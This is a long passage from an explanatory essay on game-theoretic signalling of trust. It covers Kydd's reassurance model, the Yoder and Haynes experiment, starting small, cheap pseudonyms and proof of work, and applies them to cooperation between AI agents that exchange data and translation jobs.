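| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | no limit |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | no limit |

Yoder and Haynes list the model's predictions for three levels of trust (t) and six stakes ratios (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 2), and the formulas reproduce their list. At t = 1/3, the list shows separation at ratios of 0.8 and 1. A ratio of 2 is exactly the upper edge of the range for separation, where a cooperator is indifferent, and they list it as defection by everyone. The list shows separation at ratios of 1 and 2 when t = 1/2, and only at 2 when t = 2/3.

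Below the window, exploiters sometimes or always cooperate in the first round, so cooperating first is weaker evidence of trustworthiness, or none. Above it, nobody cooperates. Defection by everyone in both rounds is also an equilibrium, whatever the stakes and the level of trust. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, on the grounds that players who trust each other enough are unlikely to settle on defection when both would do better by cooperating. That assumption is less safe for a new population of AI agents.

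### How small is a small first step?

People with little trust in each other often start with a small deal, and the model partly supports this practice. The less trust there is, the smaller the first step has to be. A smaller step can still be credible because an exploiter in a distrustful population will probably meet another exploiter. It therefore rarely gains from looking honest, and even a modest sacrifice deters it from trying.

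But the sizes in the table are larger than a typical trial order. At t = 0.4, the data agent's level of trust in the earlier examples, the first job must be worth at least 80% of the second. A trial order worth a tenth of the main job separates the types only if t is between about 0.045 and 0.05. If t is higher, exploiters will fill the small order too, and if it is lower, cooperators won't fill it.

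The window also gets very narrow as t falls. Its upper edge is 1/(1 − 2t) times its lower edge, which is a factor of 3 at t = 1/3, 1.25 at t = 0.1, and only about 1.02 at t = 0.01. With these payoffs, the window stays open at any level of trust above zero, but agents need a precise estimate of t to choose an α inside it. Suppose two agents believe t is 0.1 and choose α = 0.22, near the middle of the window. An error of two percentage points in either direction is enough to make the signal fail. If t is really 0.08, the window ends at 0.19 and the first job is too risky for cooperators. If t is really 0.12, the window starts at 0.24 and exploiters will take part.

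### When the window closes altogether

Whether a window is guaranteed to exist also depends on the payoffs. Being trusted was worth the same to both types in the experiment, but in the two firms' exchange it was worth 2 units to an exploiter and only 1 to a cooperator.

Put the firms' payoffs into the two-round model. An exploiter that cooperates first gives up α, whatever its partner does, and gains 2 units in the second round with probability t. It stays out if α is at least 2t, as before. A cooperator's first move costs α(1 − 2t) on average, but the trust it earns is worth only 1 unit, again with probability t. It therefore goes in only if

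α ≤ t/(1 − 2t)

At t = 0.4 this still leaves a usable window, in which the first job is worth between 0.8 and 2 times the second and only a cooperator will go first. The two limits meet at 0.5 when t = 1/4, and there is no window at lower values of t. At t = 0.1, a cooperator will risk a first job worth up to 0.125 times the second, while an exploiter will do one worth up to 0.2 times. An exploiter will therefore do any first job that a cooperator would, so going first doesn't show that an agent is a cooperator, whatever the stakes.

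An unsecured first act can't separate honest agents from exploiters when trust is low and a successful cheat earns much more than an honest partner does, even though separating them matters most when trust is low. The condition in Kydd's 2000 result excludes this case. It is not enough that both types would lose the same amount if a partner cheated them. At low trust, the first move nearly always meets an exploiter and both types lose nearly the same amount, so the outcome depends on which type gains more in the rare case that the move succeeds.

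### What 321 players did

Yoder and Haynes ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 players, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. Each session repeated the two-round game between 24 and 43 times with new random pairs, and the players could not talk. The software set each player's type by assigning one of the two sets of payoffs. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was a cooperator, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The stakes ratio also varied at random over the six values. After the first round, each player guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and reported how sure they were.

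The researchers wanted to give the theory an easy test. In 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that every cooperator will cooperate first, and in 14 of them that every pair of cooperators will also cooperate in the second round. The researchers had first run trial sessions at only one level of trust, t = 1/3, found much less cooperation than predicted, and then added the two higher levels.

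The signal worked much as it should in theory. At α = 0.2, cooperators made just under 60% of the cooperative first moves. If the three levels of trust came up about equally often, half of all players were cooperators, so cooperating first at that stake was only weak evidence of being one. At α = 2, cooperators made nearly 85% of the cooperative first moves. Players also became surer of a partner that had cooperated when more was at stake.

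As the stakes rose, exploiters' cooperation fell sharply between α = 0.2 and 0.4 and more slowly after that, while cooperators' cooperation stayed roughly level up to 0.6 and then dropped. The gap was widest at intermediate stakes, where cooperative openings were still fairly common and already fairly informative.

Later cooperation between two cooperators was therefore lowest at the two ends, 0.2 and 2, and highest in the middle. The same pattern appeared even at t = 2/3, where, under the model, cooperators should trust each other anyway. Players relied on the signal over a wider range of conditions than the theory requires.

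But cooperation was low even at the top of the U. With all levels of trust pooled, just over 40% of cooperator pairs cooperated in the second round at the best stakes, α = 0.6. With high trust, the best figure was 54%, at α = 1, where the model predicts 100%. A pair fails if either player defects, so these figures understate how often individual players cooperated. If partners chose independently, a 40% success rate would mean that each still cooperated only about 63% of the time.

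With low trust (t = 1/3), between 60% and 80% of cooperator pairs failed at stakes from 0.4 to 1. The model predicts some failures at 0.4 and 0.6 but clean separation at 0.8 and 1, so the failures at the two higher stakes are the anomaly.

### Cooperators that do not dare

Much of the shortfall came from cooperators who avoided a risk worth taking. Yoder and Haynes worked out when a cooperator should have cooperated first, given how the other players actually behaved. Under those conditions, cooperators defected 43.4% of the time. At high trust and α = 0.6, cooperating first earned 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

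The timid players also judged their partners less accurately. When a partner cooperated, cooperators who had defected raised their estimate that the partner was trustworthy by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for those who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. The researchers concede that risk aversion may explain some of the defections, but it wouldn't make anyone worse at guessing. They think many of these players were too pessimistic. Experience didn't help, as behaviour barely changed from the early games to the late ones.

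Timid cooperators also change the calculation for everyone else. A cooperator that defects first loses its partner's trust and then defects again, so its partner can't tell it from an exploiter. If only a share c of cooperators go first, the formulas should use ct instead of t. With t = 1/3 and c = 0.6, effective trust falls to 0.2, and the window shifts from 0.67–2 to 0.40–0.67. That would fit the trial sessions, where success peaked at lower stakes than the researchers had expected. Each cooperator that holds back also gives the others more reason to hold back.

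Developers could train cooperators among AI agents to go first whenever the calculation favours it, and these agents need not be as pessimistic as the students. For this to work, developers would have to train most cooperators in the population this way, and partners would have to know that they had.

### Can anyone find the right stakes?

The strongest critics of the theory are *offensive realists*, who hold that states can't know each other's intentions and so must prepare for the worst. Yoder and Haynes summarise their objection as a Goldilocks problem, in which the conditions for a credible cooperative gesture are hardly ever just right. When states feel insecure, a gesture large enough to mean something is too dangerous even for a peaceful state. When they feel safe, an aggressive state can safely make the gesture too, and will do so to put its victim off guard.

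Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, made this argument about military gestures. To show that it is peaceful, a state often has to make itself easier to attack. When defence has the advantage, even aggressive states buy defensive weapons, so a peaceful state must make a large concession to stand out. This limits the solution scholars had hoped for, in which a state buys only defensive weapons and so protects itself without threatening anyone. Montgomery concluded that states can reveal their motives safely only if offensive and defensive weapons are easy to tell apart and neither has the advantage. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, went further, arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Kydd was among the scholars who replied in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*.

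Kydd argued in the 2005 book that states don't have to wait for the right conditions, because they can choose how much to risk. In a passage that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd wrote that a suitable gesture exists "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". A state that trusts its rival less has to begin with a smaller gesture.

The experiment partly supports both sides. At intermediate stakes, players made cooperative openings fairly often, these openings were informative, and partners acted on them. If the Goldilocks problem were as bad as the critics say, such openings would have been either worthless or absent at every level of stakes. The result counts against Rosato's claim that behaviour is no guide, at least for players who know each other's possible payoffs.

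Prior trust, however, mattered much more than Kydd's conclusion suggests. Cooperators opened with cooperation less often as trust fell, and pairs of them succeeded significantly more often at high trust than at moderate or low trust. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may still describe how some people behave. They also point out that the window shrinks as trust falls in Kydd's own model, so lower success at low trust does not refute the model's logic.

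The experiment leaves the main question open for two reasons. First, the software set α and told the players its value, so the experiment shows what happens at given stakes, but not whether two wary parties could agree on the right ones. Second, the lowest trust it tested was 1/3, where the window's upper edge is still three times its lower edge, while the hard case for Kydd is trust of 0.1 or less.

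Yoder has since become more doubtful about reassurance, and *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that models of this kind rest on several assumptions that make it look too easy. They often leave out shifts in power, but a state that is weak now and expects to be strong later has every reason to behave well until it is strong. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had shown no significant wish to overturn the international order, but cooperating with American-led institutions also helped it avoid containment and keep growing. Its good behaviour was therefore consistent with either accepting that order or planning to overturn it later.

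A rising exploiter expects the second round to be much larger than the first, which in Kydd's model means a small α. It will therefore accept a loss from cooperating now. The partner may not see this, because it judges the first move by its present size.

Yoder also compares reassurance with threats. A leader who makes a public threat can suffer politically for backing down, but a leader who means the threat loses nothing by making it. Such a signal *ties the hands* of the sender. Most gestures of reassurance instead *sink costs*, meaning that the sender bears a loss whether or not it is honest. Disarming, for instance, leaves even a peaceful state exposed to third parties. Cooperators then become reluctant to make large gestures, so exploiters need only match small ones. For AI agents, the equivalent of tied hands would be a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats, but only an enforcer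 could hold it. An agent without an enforcer must rely on acts that put something of its own at risk.

### Where AI agents depart from the model

Software agents can adjust the size of a first act more easily than states can. A government can't easily offer 22% of an arms reduction, but the data agent can split 10,000 records into a first batch of 1,800 and a second of 8,200, which makes α about 0.22 if every record is worth the same. Agents could also apply the formulas before each deal with very little computation.

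Some work can't be divided this way. Half a software patch may be useless, and a password or trade secret is given away all at once. If two agents can only trade jobs of equal size, α must be 1. A first act then separates the types only if t is between 1/4 and 1/2 with the experiment's payoffs, or between 1/3 and 1/2 with the two firms' payoffs. Even when work can be divided, the first job may turn out to be the main one. If the first 1,800 records are enough to train the partner's model, the second batch is worth little.

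The model also assumes that each player knows what the other stood to gain and lose. Yoder and Haynes could show the payoffs on a screen, but a stranger can't see an AI agent's payoffs, so an act that looks like a sacrifice may have involved almost no loss. A translation that costs one agent real money may cost another nothing if its owner has idle capacity. An exploiter in that second position could still find a first delivery worthwhile.

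The sender's patience is another unknown. In *A Question of Costliness* (2019), Haynes found that states have trouble telling how costly a signal was when they don't know how far ahead the sender is looking. Short horizons can make signals more credible, since an impatient exploiter won't accept a loss now for a chance to cheat later. Under other conditions, short horizons lead to hedging, which makes it harder for a peaceful state to show its intentions.

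In Kydd's model, if an agent values the second round at δ times its face value, both limits of the window shrink by that factor. Suppose δ is either 1 or 0.5, and a partner can't tell which. The first job must be large enough to deter a patient exploiter, which requires α ≥ 2t, and small enough for an impatient cooperator to risk, which requires α ≤ t/(1 − 2t). At t = 1/3, stakes between 0.67 and 1 meet both conditions. No stake does when t is below 1/4, as in the two firms' case, because the window's upper limit for any given δ is then less than twice its lower limit, while the uncertainty about patience is a factor of two.

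An agent's type may change between rounds, because its owner can change its instructions or its developer can replace the underlying language model. The first delivery is then evidence about the earlier version of the agent rather than the current one. The model also draws the two types independently, which makes sense for strangers, but two agents that run on the same language model with similar instructions are more likely to share a type. An exploiter that suspects it is facing a copy of itself has less reason to imitate a cooperator, since a copy is a poor target, while a cooperator that suspects the same has more reason to go first. If agents could verify that they were this similar, it would help cooperators, but they would be relying on information from outside the first act.

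Finally, both players in Kydd's model see the first move correctly. A delivery between agents can fail because of a timeout or a wrong file format, and the partner may mistake the failure for cheating. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, included such errors in a model of two groups whose members meet in successive generations. Each member remembers only whether an opponent seemed to cooperate last time, and that memory is sometimes wrong. Before the next meeting, the older of the two members can give up some of its payoff to send a private reassurance.

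Here too, reassurance works only when its cost is neither too low nor too high, although the model differs a good deal from Kydd's. Peaceful members send the signal only after a bad experience. Even when the cost is in the right range, members of hostile groups imitate the signal often enough to leave the receiver indifferent between trusting and not trusting, so it never fully separates peaceful from hostile senders. The signals still prevent some conflicts that misunderstandings would have started, but they don't shorten a conflict already under way.

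The results change if the messages can leak. A public record of a single attempt at reassurance can lock both groups into lasting peace if the attempt succeeded, or lasting distrust if it failed. Whether agents should publish their first deals therefore depends on how later partners would interpret a failure. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov favour public pledges where audiences can coordinate on forgiveness after a success, and private channels where they can't.

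## Exploiters that cooperate first, and how later rounds expose them

An unsecured first act identifies a cooperator only if exploiters wouldn't do the same, and they often will when the first job is small compared with the second. The first delivery then shows only that the agent expects to get something for it, which is repayment for a cooperator and a chance to steal for an exploiter.

How much the partner should learn depends on how common this imitation is. Suppose every cooperator makes the first act and each exploiter makes it with probability q. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence, gives the trust that the act deserves:

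**t′ = t / (t + (1 − t)q)**

Suppose t = 1/3 and q = 1/2. Of six partners, both of the two cooperators deliver, and so do two of the four exploiters. Half of the agents that deliver are cooperators, so trust rises only from 1/3 to 1/2. It would rise to 2/3 if q were 1/4, and stay at 1/3 if q were 1. The evidence is also weaker if some cooperators hesitate to go first. If only a share c of cooperators go first, ct replaces t in the numerator and denominator, while 1 − t stays the same. When c equals q, delivering first doesn't help distinguish cooperators from exploiters.

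The formula is undefined when the partner expected neither type to go first, because it then divides zero by zero. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2005) illustrates one solution with applicants to an economics PhD. Most people would hate the course and a few would love it. If the university rejects everyone because it assumes any applicant would probably hate the course, nobody applies. But someone who would hate it loses by applying whether or not they are admitted, so the university should infer that anyone who does apply would love it. Similarly, a partner surprised by a first act can ask whether an exploiter could have gained from it under any response.

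### How often an exploiter should imitate

Exploiters choose q, and the best choice depends on how wary the partner is. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, work this out for a trust game that the same two players play twice. In that game, the first repayment is the informative act, and the same rule applies to it.

In the two firms' trust game, the data agent delivers if its trust is at least one half, and its trust starts at 0.4. If every exploiter repaid the first job, trust would stay at 0.4 and the data agent would not deliver again, so exploiters would gain nothing by repaying. If no exploiter repaid, anyone who did would look like a cooperator, so every exploiter would want to repay. In equilibrium, exploiters repay the first job with probability q = 2/3, and a repayment raises trust to exactly one half. The data agent is then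 indifferent between delivering and not delivering, and it delivers the second job half the time. This makes the exploiter indifferent too, since by repaying it gives up 1 unit now for an even chance of gaining 2 later.

When exploiters imitate cooperators, repayment of the first job becomes weaker evidence that a partner is trustworthy, but delivering that job also becomes safer. Partners now repay 80% of first jobs, so delivering returns 1.6 units on average, compared with 0.8 in a single deal. The data agent gains by delivering the first job whenever t is above 1/4, rather than the 1/2 required in a single deal.

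### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Over a long series of rounds, an exploiter can imitate a cooperator nearly completely. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) tried to explain why people in experiments cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Two selfish players who know each other to be selfish should never cooperate. Both will defect in the last round whatever happens in the round before, so they have no reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

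The paper adds the assumption that one player, Col, assigns a small probability t to the other, Row, being able to play only *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Otherwise Row is selfish. If we set the payoff for mutual defection in the firms' prisoner's dilemma to 0, mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round, cheating a cooperator is worth 2 and being cheated is worth −1.

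- If Row ever does something that a tit-for-tat player would not do, Col knows that Row is selfish, and both defect from then on for nothing.
- Col can cooperate until Row first defects, and defect afterwards. With n rounds left, this brings n if Row plays tit-for-tat and −1 at worst if Row is selfish. Col can therefore count on at least tn − 1.
- A selfish Row that copies tit-for-tat ends up within 3 units of whatever Col gets, because their totals can differ by only one unanswered defection. So copying also brings Row an amount that grows with n.
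- Defecting against a cooperating Col brings Row 2 units, once. When enough rounds remain, copying is worth more.

With these payoffs, "enough" means more than (8 + 2t)/t rounds, regardless of the length of the series. At t = 0.1, that is more than 82 rounds, so in a series of 1,000, a selfish Row acts exactly like a tit-for-tat player for the first 918. Defection probably starts much later, since Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose. In one of their examples, defection is possible in ten rounds under the formula, but one would expect it only in the last round.

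Both kinds of Row behave alike in those 918 rounds, so Col's estimate is still 0.1 when they end. Cooperation can survive even when Col knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row isn't sure that Col knows. Row keeps up the pretence in the hope that Col believes it, and Col pretends to, because both earn more that way.

A cooperator, as defined earlier, prefers mutual cooperation to cheating but doesn't follow a fixed rule from round to round as a tit-for-tat player does. Kreps and colleagues also modeled cooperators and got a weaker result, in which cooperation until the last few rounds is one possible equilibrium and constant defection is another. Cooperation also requires each player to be unsure whether the other is selfish. If everyone knows that Row is selfish, Row will defect in the last round, so Col has no reason to cooperate in that round, even if Col prefers mutual cooperation. Cooperation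 then unravels back to the first round, as before.

The repeated games in *CoopEval* were a similarly poor guide to how the language models treated a stranger they met only once.

### What people do when the future disappears

A record of cooperation in a repeated game doesn't show why a player cooperated, so *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) had players state their choices for different cases. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved before the other and each round had a 40% chance of being the last. Each player gave one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Second movers gave both choices twice, once for a first mover that cooperated and once for one that defected.

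Second movers chose to defect whatever happened in 44% of cases. In 33%, they repaid cooperation only if the game was going to continue. The researchers call this reputation building, and it produced 57% of all cooperative acts by second movers. In 6% of cases, second movers repaid cooperation in the last round as well, and in just under 5% they always cooperated. The overall cooperation rate was 48% when another round was to follow and 15% in last rounds.

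These figures give a rough idea of q among people. Excluding the 13% of choices that fit none of the patterns, about one second mover in eight would repay a cooperator in a last round. Seeing a second mover repay in an earlier round raises that chance to one in four, which is still far from enough to justify handing over anything valuable. The sample was small, with 30 second movers in the main treatment. Imitating cooperators to build a reputation would have earned 48.0 points on average, no better than the 48.1 from constant defection.

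Johnsen and Kvaløy ran their experiment with 196 people in Norway. A sender had 100 units and could send any part of them to a responder. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the responder decided how much to return. Everyone met four partners once and then met the same four again. The researchers announced the second meeting at the start in roughly half the sessions and kept it a surprise in the others. In the table, "repaid" means that a responder who had received something returned more than the sender had sent.

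| | Repaid at first meeting | Repaid at second meeting | Pairs that cooperated both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second meeting announced | 73% | 34% | 26% |
| Second meeting a surprise | 53% | 62% | 35% |

People who knew they would meet again behaved better at first and much worse at the end. Senders who trusted at the second meeting lost 22% on average if the meeting had been announced beforehand and gained 28% if it had not. Senders seem to have partly expected this, since money returned at the first meeting raised their trust more when the responder could not have been planning for a second.

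The theory of imitation explains the fall from 73% to 34%, but not the last column. It predicts at least as many lasting partnerships when people expect to meet again, because the same cooperators are present and imitation only adds to trust. The 34% repayment rate at the second meeting is also lower than the theory predicts. If 53% of responders repay when they have nothing to gain by it, at least that share should repay at the end of an announced series. Johnsen and Kvaløy conclude that strategic kindness crowded out genuine kindness. Perhaps senders could no longer reward good intentions, or responders could no longer show them; the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference between 26% and 35% is only just statistically significant, so the evidence for crowding out is weaker than the evidence for imitation.

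### The cost of repaying readily

The data agent could create the same surprise by not mentioning that a second job exists. It would learn more from the first job but be cheated in it more often. Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, find the same tension in foreign policy, using Britain before the First World War as their example. A state that reciprocates cooperation readily gives hostile states a strong reason to behave well, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of their intentions. Reciprocating more slowly makes the signals more credible, but the state gives up the cooperation it could have had from hostile states in the meantime.

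In the two firms' trust game, suppose the data agent follows a published rule for how often it delivers a second job after a partner has repaid the first. An exploiter loses 1 by repaying and gains 2 from a second delivery. Prior trust is again 0.4.

| Chance of a second delivery after repayment | Exploiters that repay the first job | First jobs repaid | Trust after repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 100% | 0.4 |
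| 50% | Two thirds, in the balance above | 80% | 0.5 |
| 25% | None | 40% | 1 |

The last rule identifies every partner correctly, but the data agent can hardly use what it learns. It has to turn away three out of four proven cooperators, because exploiters would start repaying if it trusted everyone who repaid. The data agent has no good way to avoid this with only two jobs of equal size, but with more jobs it can change their size.

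### Starting small

Biologists and economists both proposed gradual exchange in the late 1990s. Roberts and Sherratt (1998), in *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*, proposed raise-the-stakes, a strategy that gives very little at first and more whenever the partner matches it. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who are unsure of each other and decide together how much is at stake as they go. People seem to do something like this unprompted. In an experiment in *The development of cooperative relationships*, players gave money to a partner, and the researchers doubled each gift. Players gave more as the rounds went by and closely matched changes in what their partner gave.

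The speed of the increase matters a great deal. Suppose the data agent plans five jobs and always delivers its part first. An honest exchange is worth 1 unit per record to the translation agent. An exploiter gets 4 units per record by keeping the data without repaying, which ends the relationship. This exploiter is impatient, with a discount factor δ of 0.5. The table shows the exploiter's total, valued at the start, for each round in which it might cheat, under a schedule that grows by 40% each round and one that doubles each round.

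| Round | Records, growing by 40% | Exploiter's total if it cheats here | Records, doubling | Exploiter's total if it cheats here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 140 | 380 | 200 | 500 |
| 3 | 196 | 366 | 400 | 600 |
| 4 | 274 | 356 | 800 | 700 |
| 5 | 384 | 349 | 1,600 | 800 |

On the doubling schedule, an exploiter that waits one round earns 100 honestly and then steals 800, which is worth 400 at the start. Its total is 500, compared with 400 for cheating at once. Each further round of waiting adds another 100, so the exploiter cooperates for four rounds and then takes all 1,600 records. On the slower schedule, waiting a round brings only 380, which is less than the 400 from cheating at once, so the exploiter cheats on the first job. The data agent then loses its work on 100 records, but any partner that repays that job is safe to continue with.

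In general, when cheating is worth x times an honest exchange, an exploiter prefers to cheat now rather than next round if the stakes grow by a factor of less than (x − 1)/(δx), which is 1.5 here. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes the same trade-off for a manager with a new employee. Slow growth exposes bad workers while little is at stake, but it also delays the important work for good ones.

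The data agent also has to stick to the slow schedule. If exploiters are expected to steal in the first round, a partner that repays the first job looks honest, and both sides would then gain by skipping straight to the job of 384 records. But an exploiter that foresees this will repay the first job too, since stealing 384 records in the second round brings its total to 868. Watson treats this as a problem of renegotiation. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, which looks at the best arrangements the partners could hold to, exploiters and honest partners separate quickly, whereas a strong requirement that the plan survive renegotiation leads to a different path.

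Both that paper and Hua and Watson's conclude that gradual cooperation is viable however pessimistic the partners are at first. In Kydd's two-round model, by contrast, no stakes separated the types once trust fell below 1/4, given the firms' payoffs. The results differ because a long future lets a wary agent make the first job so small that a probable loss hardly matters, while the gains from many rounds with a good partner outweigh the risk.

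But "good" has a narrower meaning in these models. Hua and Watson count an agent as a good type if a lasting relationship is worth more to it than one betrayal, whatever its disposition. If the exploiter in the table has a discount factor of 0.8, continued honest exchange at a constant size is worth 5 units per record to it, more than the 4 it would get by stealing. The limit on growth falls to 0.94, so the exploiter won't reveal itself early even if the jobs stay the same size. This may not matter in an open-ended relationship, because such an agent has no reason to cheat. But in a series with a known end, it cheats on the last job, which is the largest if the schedule rises.

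Experiments with two rounds suggest how large that last job can safely be. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, fixed the total stakes of a twice-played prisoner's dilemma and varied how much of the total came in the second round. A larger second round gives players more reason to cooperate in the first. Beyond a certain point, though, their model predicts that mutual cooperation in the first round will increasingly be followed by defection in the second. Players did best when the second round was one and a half to two times as large as the first. A main job ten times as large as the trial order is far outside that range. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, let players divide the stakes themselves, and the players used a small first round to achieve cooperation.

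### Coming back under a new name

The slow schedule works because an agent that cheats loses all later business. An exploiter that can return under a new name avoids this loss. It can take 400 units from the first job, change its name and do the same again, so the small jobs meant to expose it become a steady income.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, members of a large population meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Some leave each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free. If names were fixed, members could sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who had misbehaved in the previous round. When names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so treating newcomers well gives everyone an incentive to cheat.

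Alternatively, everybody could stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects. In theory this gives full cooperation, but a single malicious member or mistyped key would end it permanently. A sturdier convention requires newcomers to cooperate with established members, who may defect in return some of the time. After one such round, a newcomer counts as established. Anyone who changes names must start again as a newcomer. If a tenth of the members leave each round, established members have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time to make cheating unprofitable.

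Honest newcomers bear the dues too. When a tenth of members leave each round, dues reduce the population's total payoff by about 5% of what full cooperation would bring, and when a fifth leave, by about 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large population where members occasionally make mistakes. Dues would be a heavier burden for AI agents that firms start and stop at will, since a short-lived agent has few rounds to make up for them. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* reaches a similar result for evolving populations. Tit-for-tat is not stable against members that keep changing names unless a new identity costs enough, and members that judge others by their record can survive only if they rarely cooperate with strangers.

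An unsecured first act can serve as a newcomer's dues. Friedman and Resnick cite a study of people who traded cards for the game *Magic* online, where a trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the established trader would reciprocate. Exploiters can copy a first delivery, so it doesn't show the newcomer's disposition, but it is still useful because it makes the newcomer's name worth keeping. It helps if the partner benefits from the delivery. Friedman and Resnick note that schemes in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation waste more than schemes in which newcomers give something to established members.

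Requiring money or compute for each new name would also work, but it could exclude poorer members. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to poor members as to rich ones, so a fee that deters the rich from cheating keeps the poor out. They prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once in each community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The holder stays anonymous but can't start again with a clean record. Because one owner can run thousands of AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner. Otherwise, an owner whose agent was banned for exploiting others could return with another agent.

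### A different agent under the same name

Even a permanent name doesn't guarantee that the same agent is behind it. In *The Evolution of Reciprocity*, André (2010) asks why past conduct should predict future conduct. Most evolutionary models assume that it does by sorting individuals into fixed social types, such as defectors and reciprocators. André finds this implausible for animals with complex brains, which can treat each partner differently and change course at any time. If promises are unreliable because the speaker can act differently later, past behaviour should be unreliable too.

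André proposes instead that cooperation reveals an individual's current incentives. In the model, mutual help with a given partner brings a player either a net benefit or a net loss, depending on the player's current situation. Only the player knows which, and the situation can change between moves. Players copy their partner's last move while mutual help would benefit them and defect while it wouldn't. In André's illustration, two players help each other until one player's situation changes in the fourth round. That player defects, the partner follows, and cooperation resumes in the eighth round after the situation has changed back. Past conduct is a useful guide in the model because situations tend to last. People's situations often last too, because skills and wealth change slowly.

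An AI agent's situation can change with one edit to its instructions, but an agent whose model and instructions stay the same may have a more stable type than a person. André allows that fixed types can sustain reciprocity where a simple mechanism ties later actions to earlier ones, as it might between a plant and the bacteria in its roots. Unmodified software could be closer to that case than a human trader is.

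If a partner may occasionally change, trust in it should decline gradually without new evidence. Suppose the data agent is certain that its partner is a cooperator, but each round brings a 10% chance that the owner replaces the partner with an agent drawn from a population where t is 0.4. Trust should then fall to 0.94 after one round and about 0.75 after five.

An owner that plans to cheat can run a genuine cooperator through four small jobs, then change its instructions before the fifth. The record of those four jobs is genuine, and the slow schedule does not expose an exploiter because the agent was not yet one. To guard against this, the data agent would need evidence from outside the exchange that its partner has not changed. Without that evidence, it can keep every job small enough that the owner would lose more in future business than it could gain by stealing the work.

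## Why spending compute says little about cooperativeness

An agent with no record and no work ready to deliver can still make a sacrifice by paying for computation and discarding the result. Before asking for the cleaned data, the translation agent could spend $20 on processor time this way and send proof that it did. Any agent can do this at any time with any partner, and the amount is easy to adjust. Computer scientists proposed much the same thing for email more than thirty years ago.

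### Paying for email with processor time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed a way to discourage junk mail without charging friends for writing to each other. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle built from the message, the recipient's address and the time, and the recipient's mail program would discard anything that arrived without a solution. The puzzle had to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many at once could not reduce the work per puzzle. A designer could set the difficulty so that solving took 10 seconds and checking took a hundredth of a second.

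*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler puzzle, which Back came up with in 1997 without knowing of theirs. It uses a hash function, a program that turns any text into a random-looking string of ones and zeros. The sender takes the recipient's address and the date, adds a number, and keeps changing the number until the function's output begins with, say, 20 zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but anyone can check the answer by running the function once. The address is part of the puzzle, so a solution made for one recipient won't work for another. Computer scientists call schemes like this *proof of work*.

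Proof of work was meant to limit junk mail, which didn't require revealing anyone's character. It relies on senders benefiting differently from each message. An honest sender values a letter more than the ten seconds of processor time needed to send it, whereas a spammer sending a million messages earns a tiny fraction of a cent from each, too little to justify the same computation.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated whether that difference was large enough. They estimated that a spam machine cost about $1 a day to run, including electricity and an internet connection. Advertisers were paying spammers about 0.005 cents a message, but had once paid as much as 0.1 cents and could afford to again. At that higher price, with about 3 buyers per 100,000 messages, each sale would cost the advertiser $33.33. That was less than the $50 a mortgage lead was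 worth, or the profit on some fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make and sold for $59.95. A spammer paid 0.1 cents a message could cover the costs and earn a wage by sending 2,000 messages a day from each machine. Limiting a machine to that number would require each puzzle to take 43 seconds.

The average honest machine sent about 60 messages a day, so it could spend 43 seconds on each. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even on the puzzles that favour fast machines least, the fastest are four times as quick as the slowest. That reduces the gap between honest senders and spammers from a factor of 33 to a factor of 8. Spammers could also solve puzzles on other people's machines by infecting them with a virus. If they controlled a million of these, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, at nearly six minutes per puzzle. That limit,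 about 11 messages an hour, would have hindered 13% of legitimate senders at a large British internet provider. Laurie and Clayton thought a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude.

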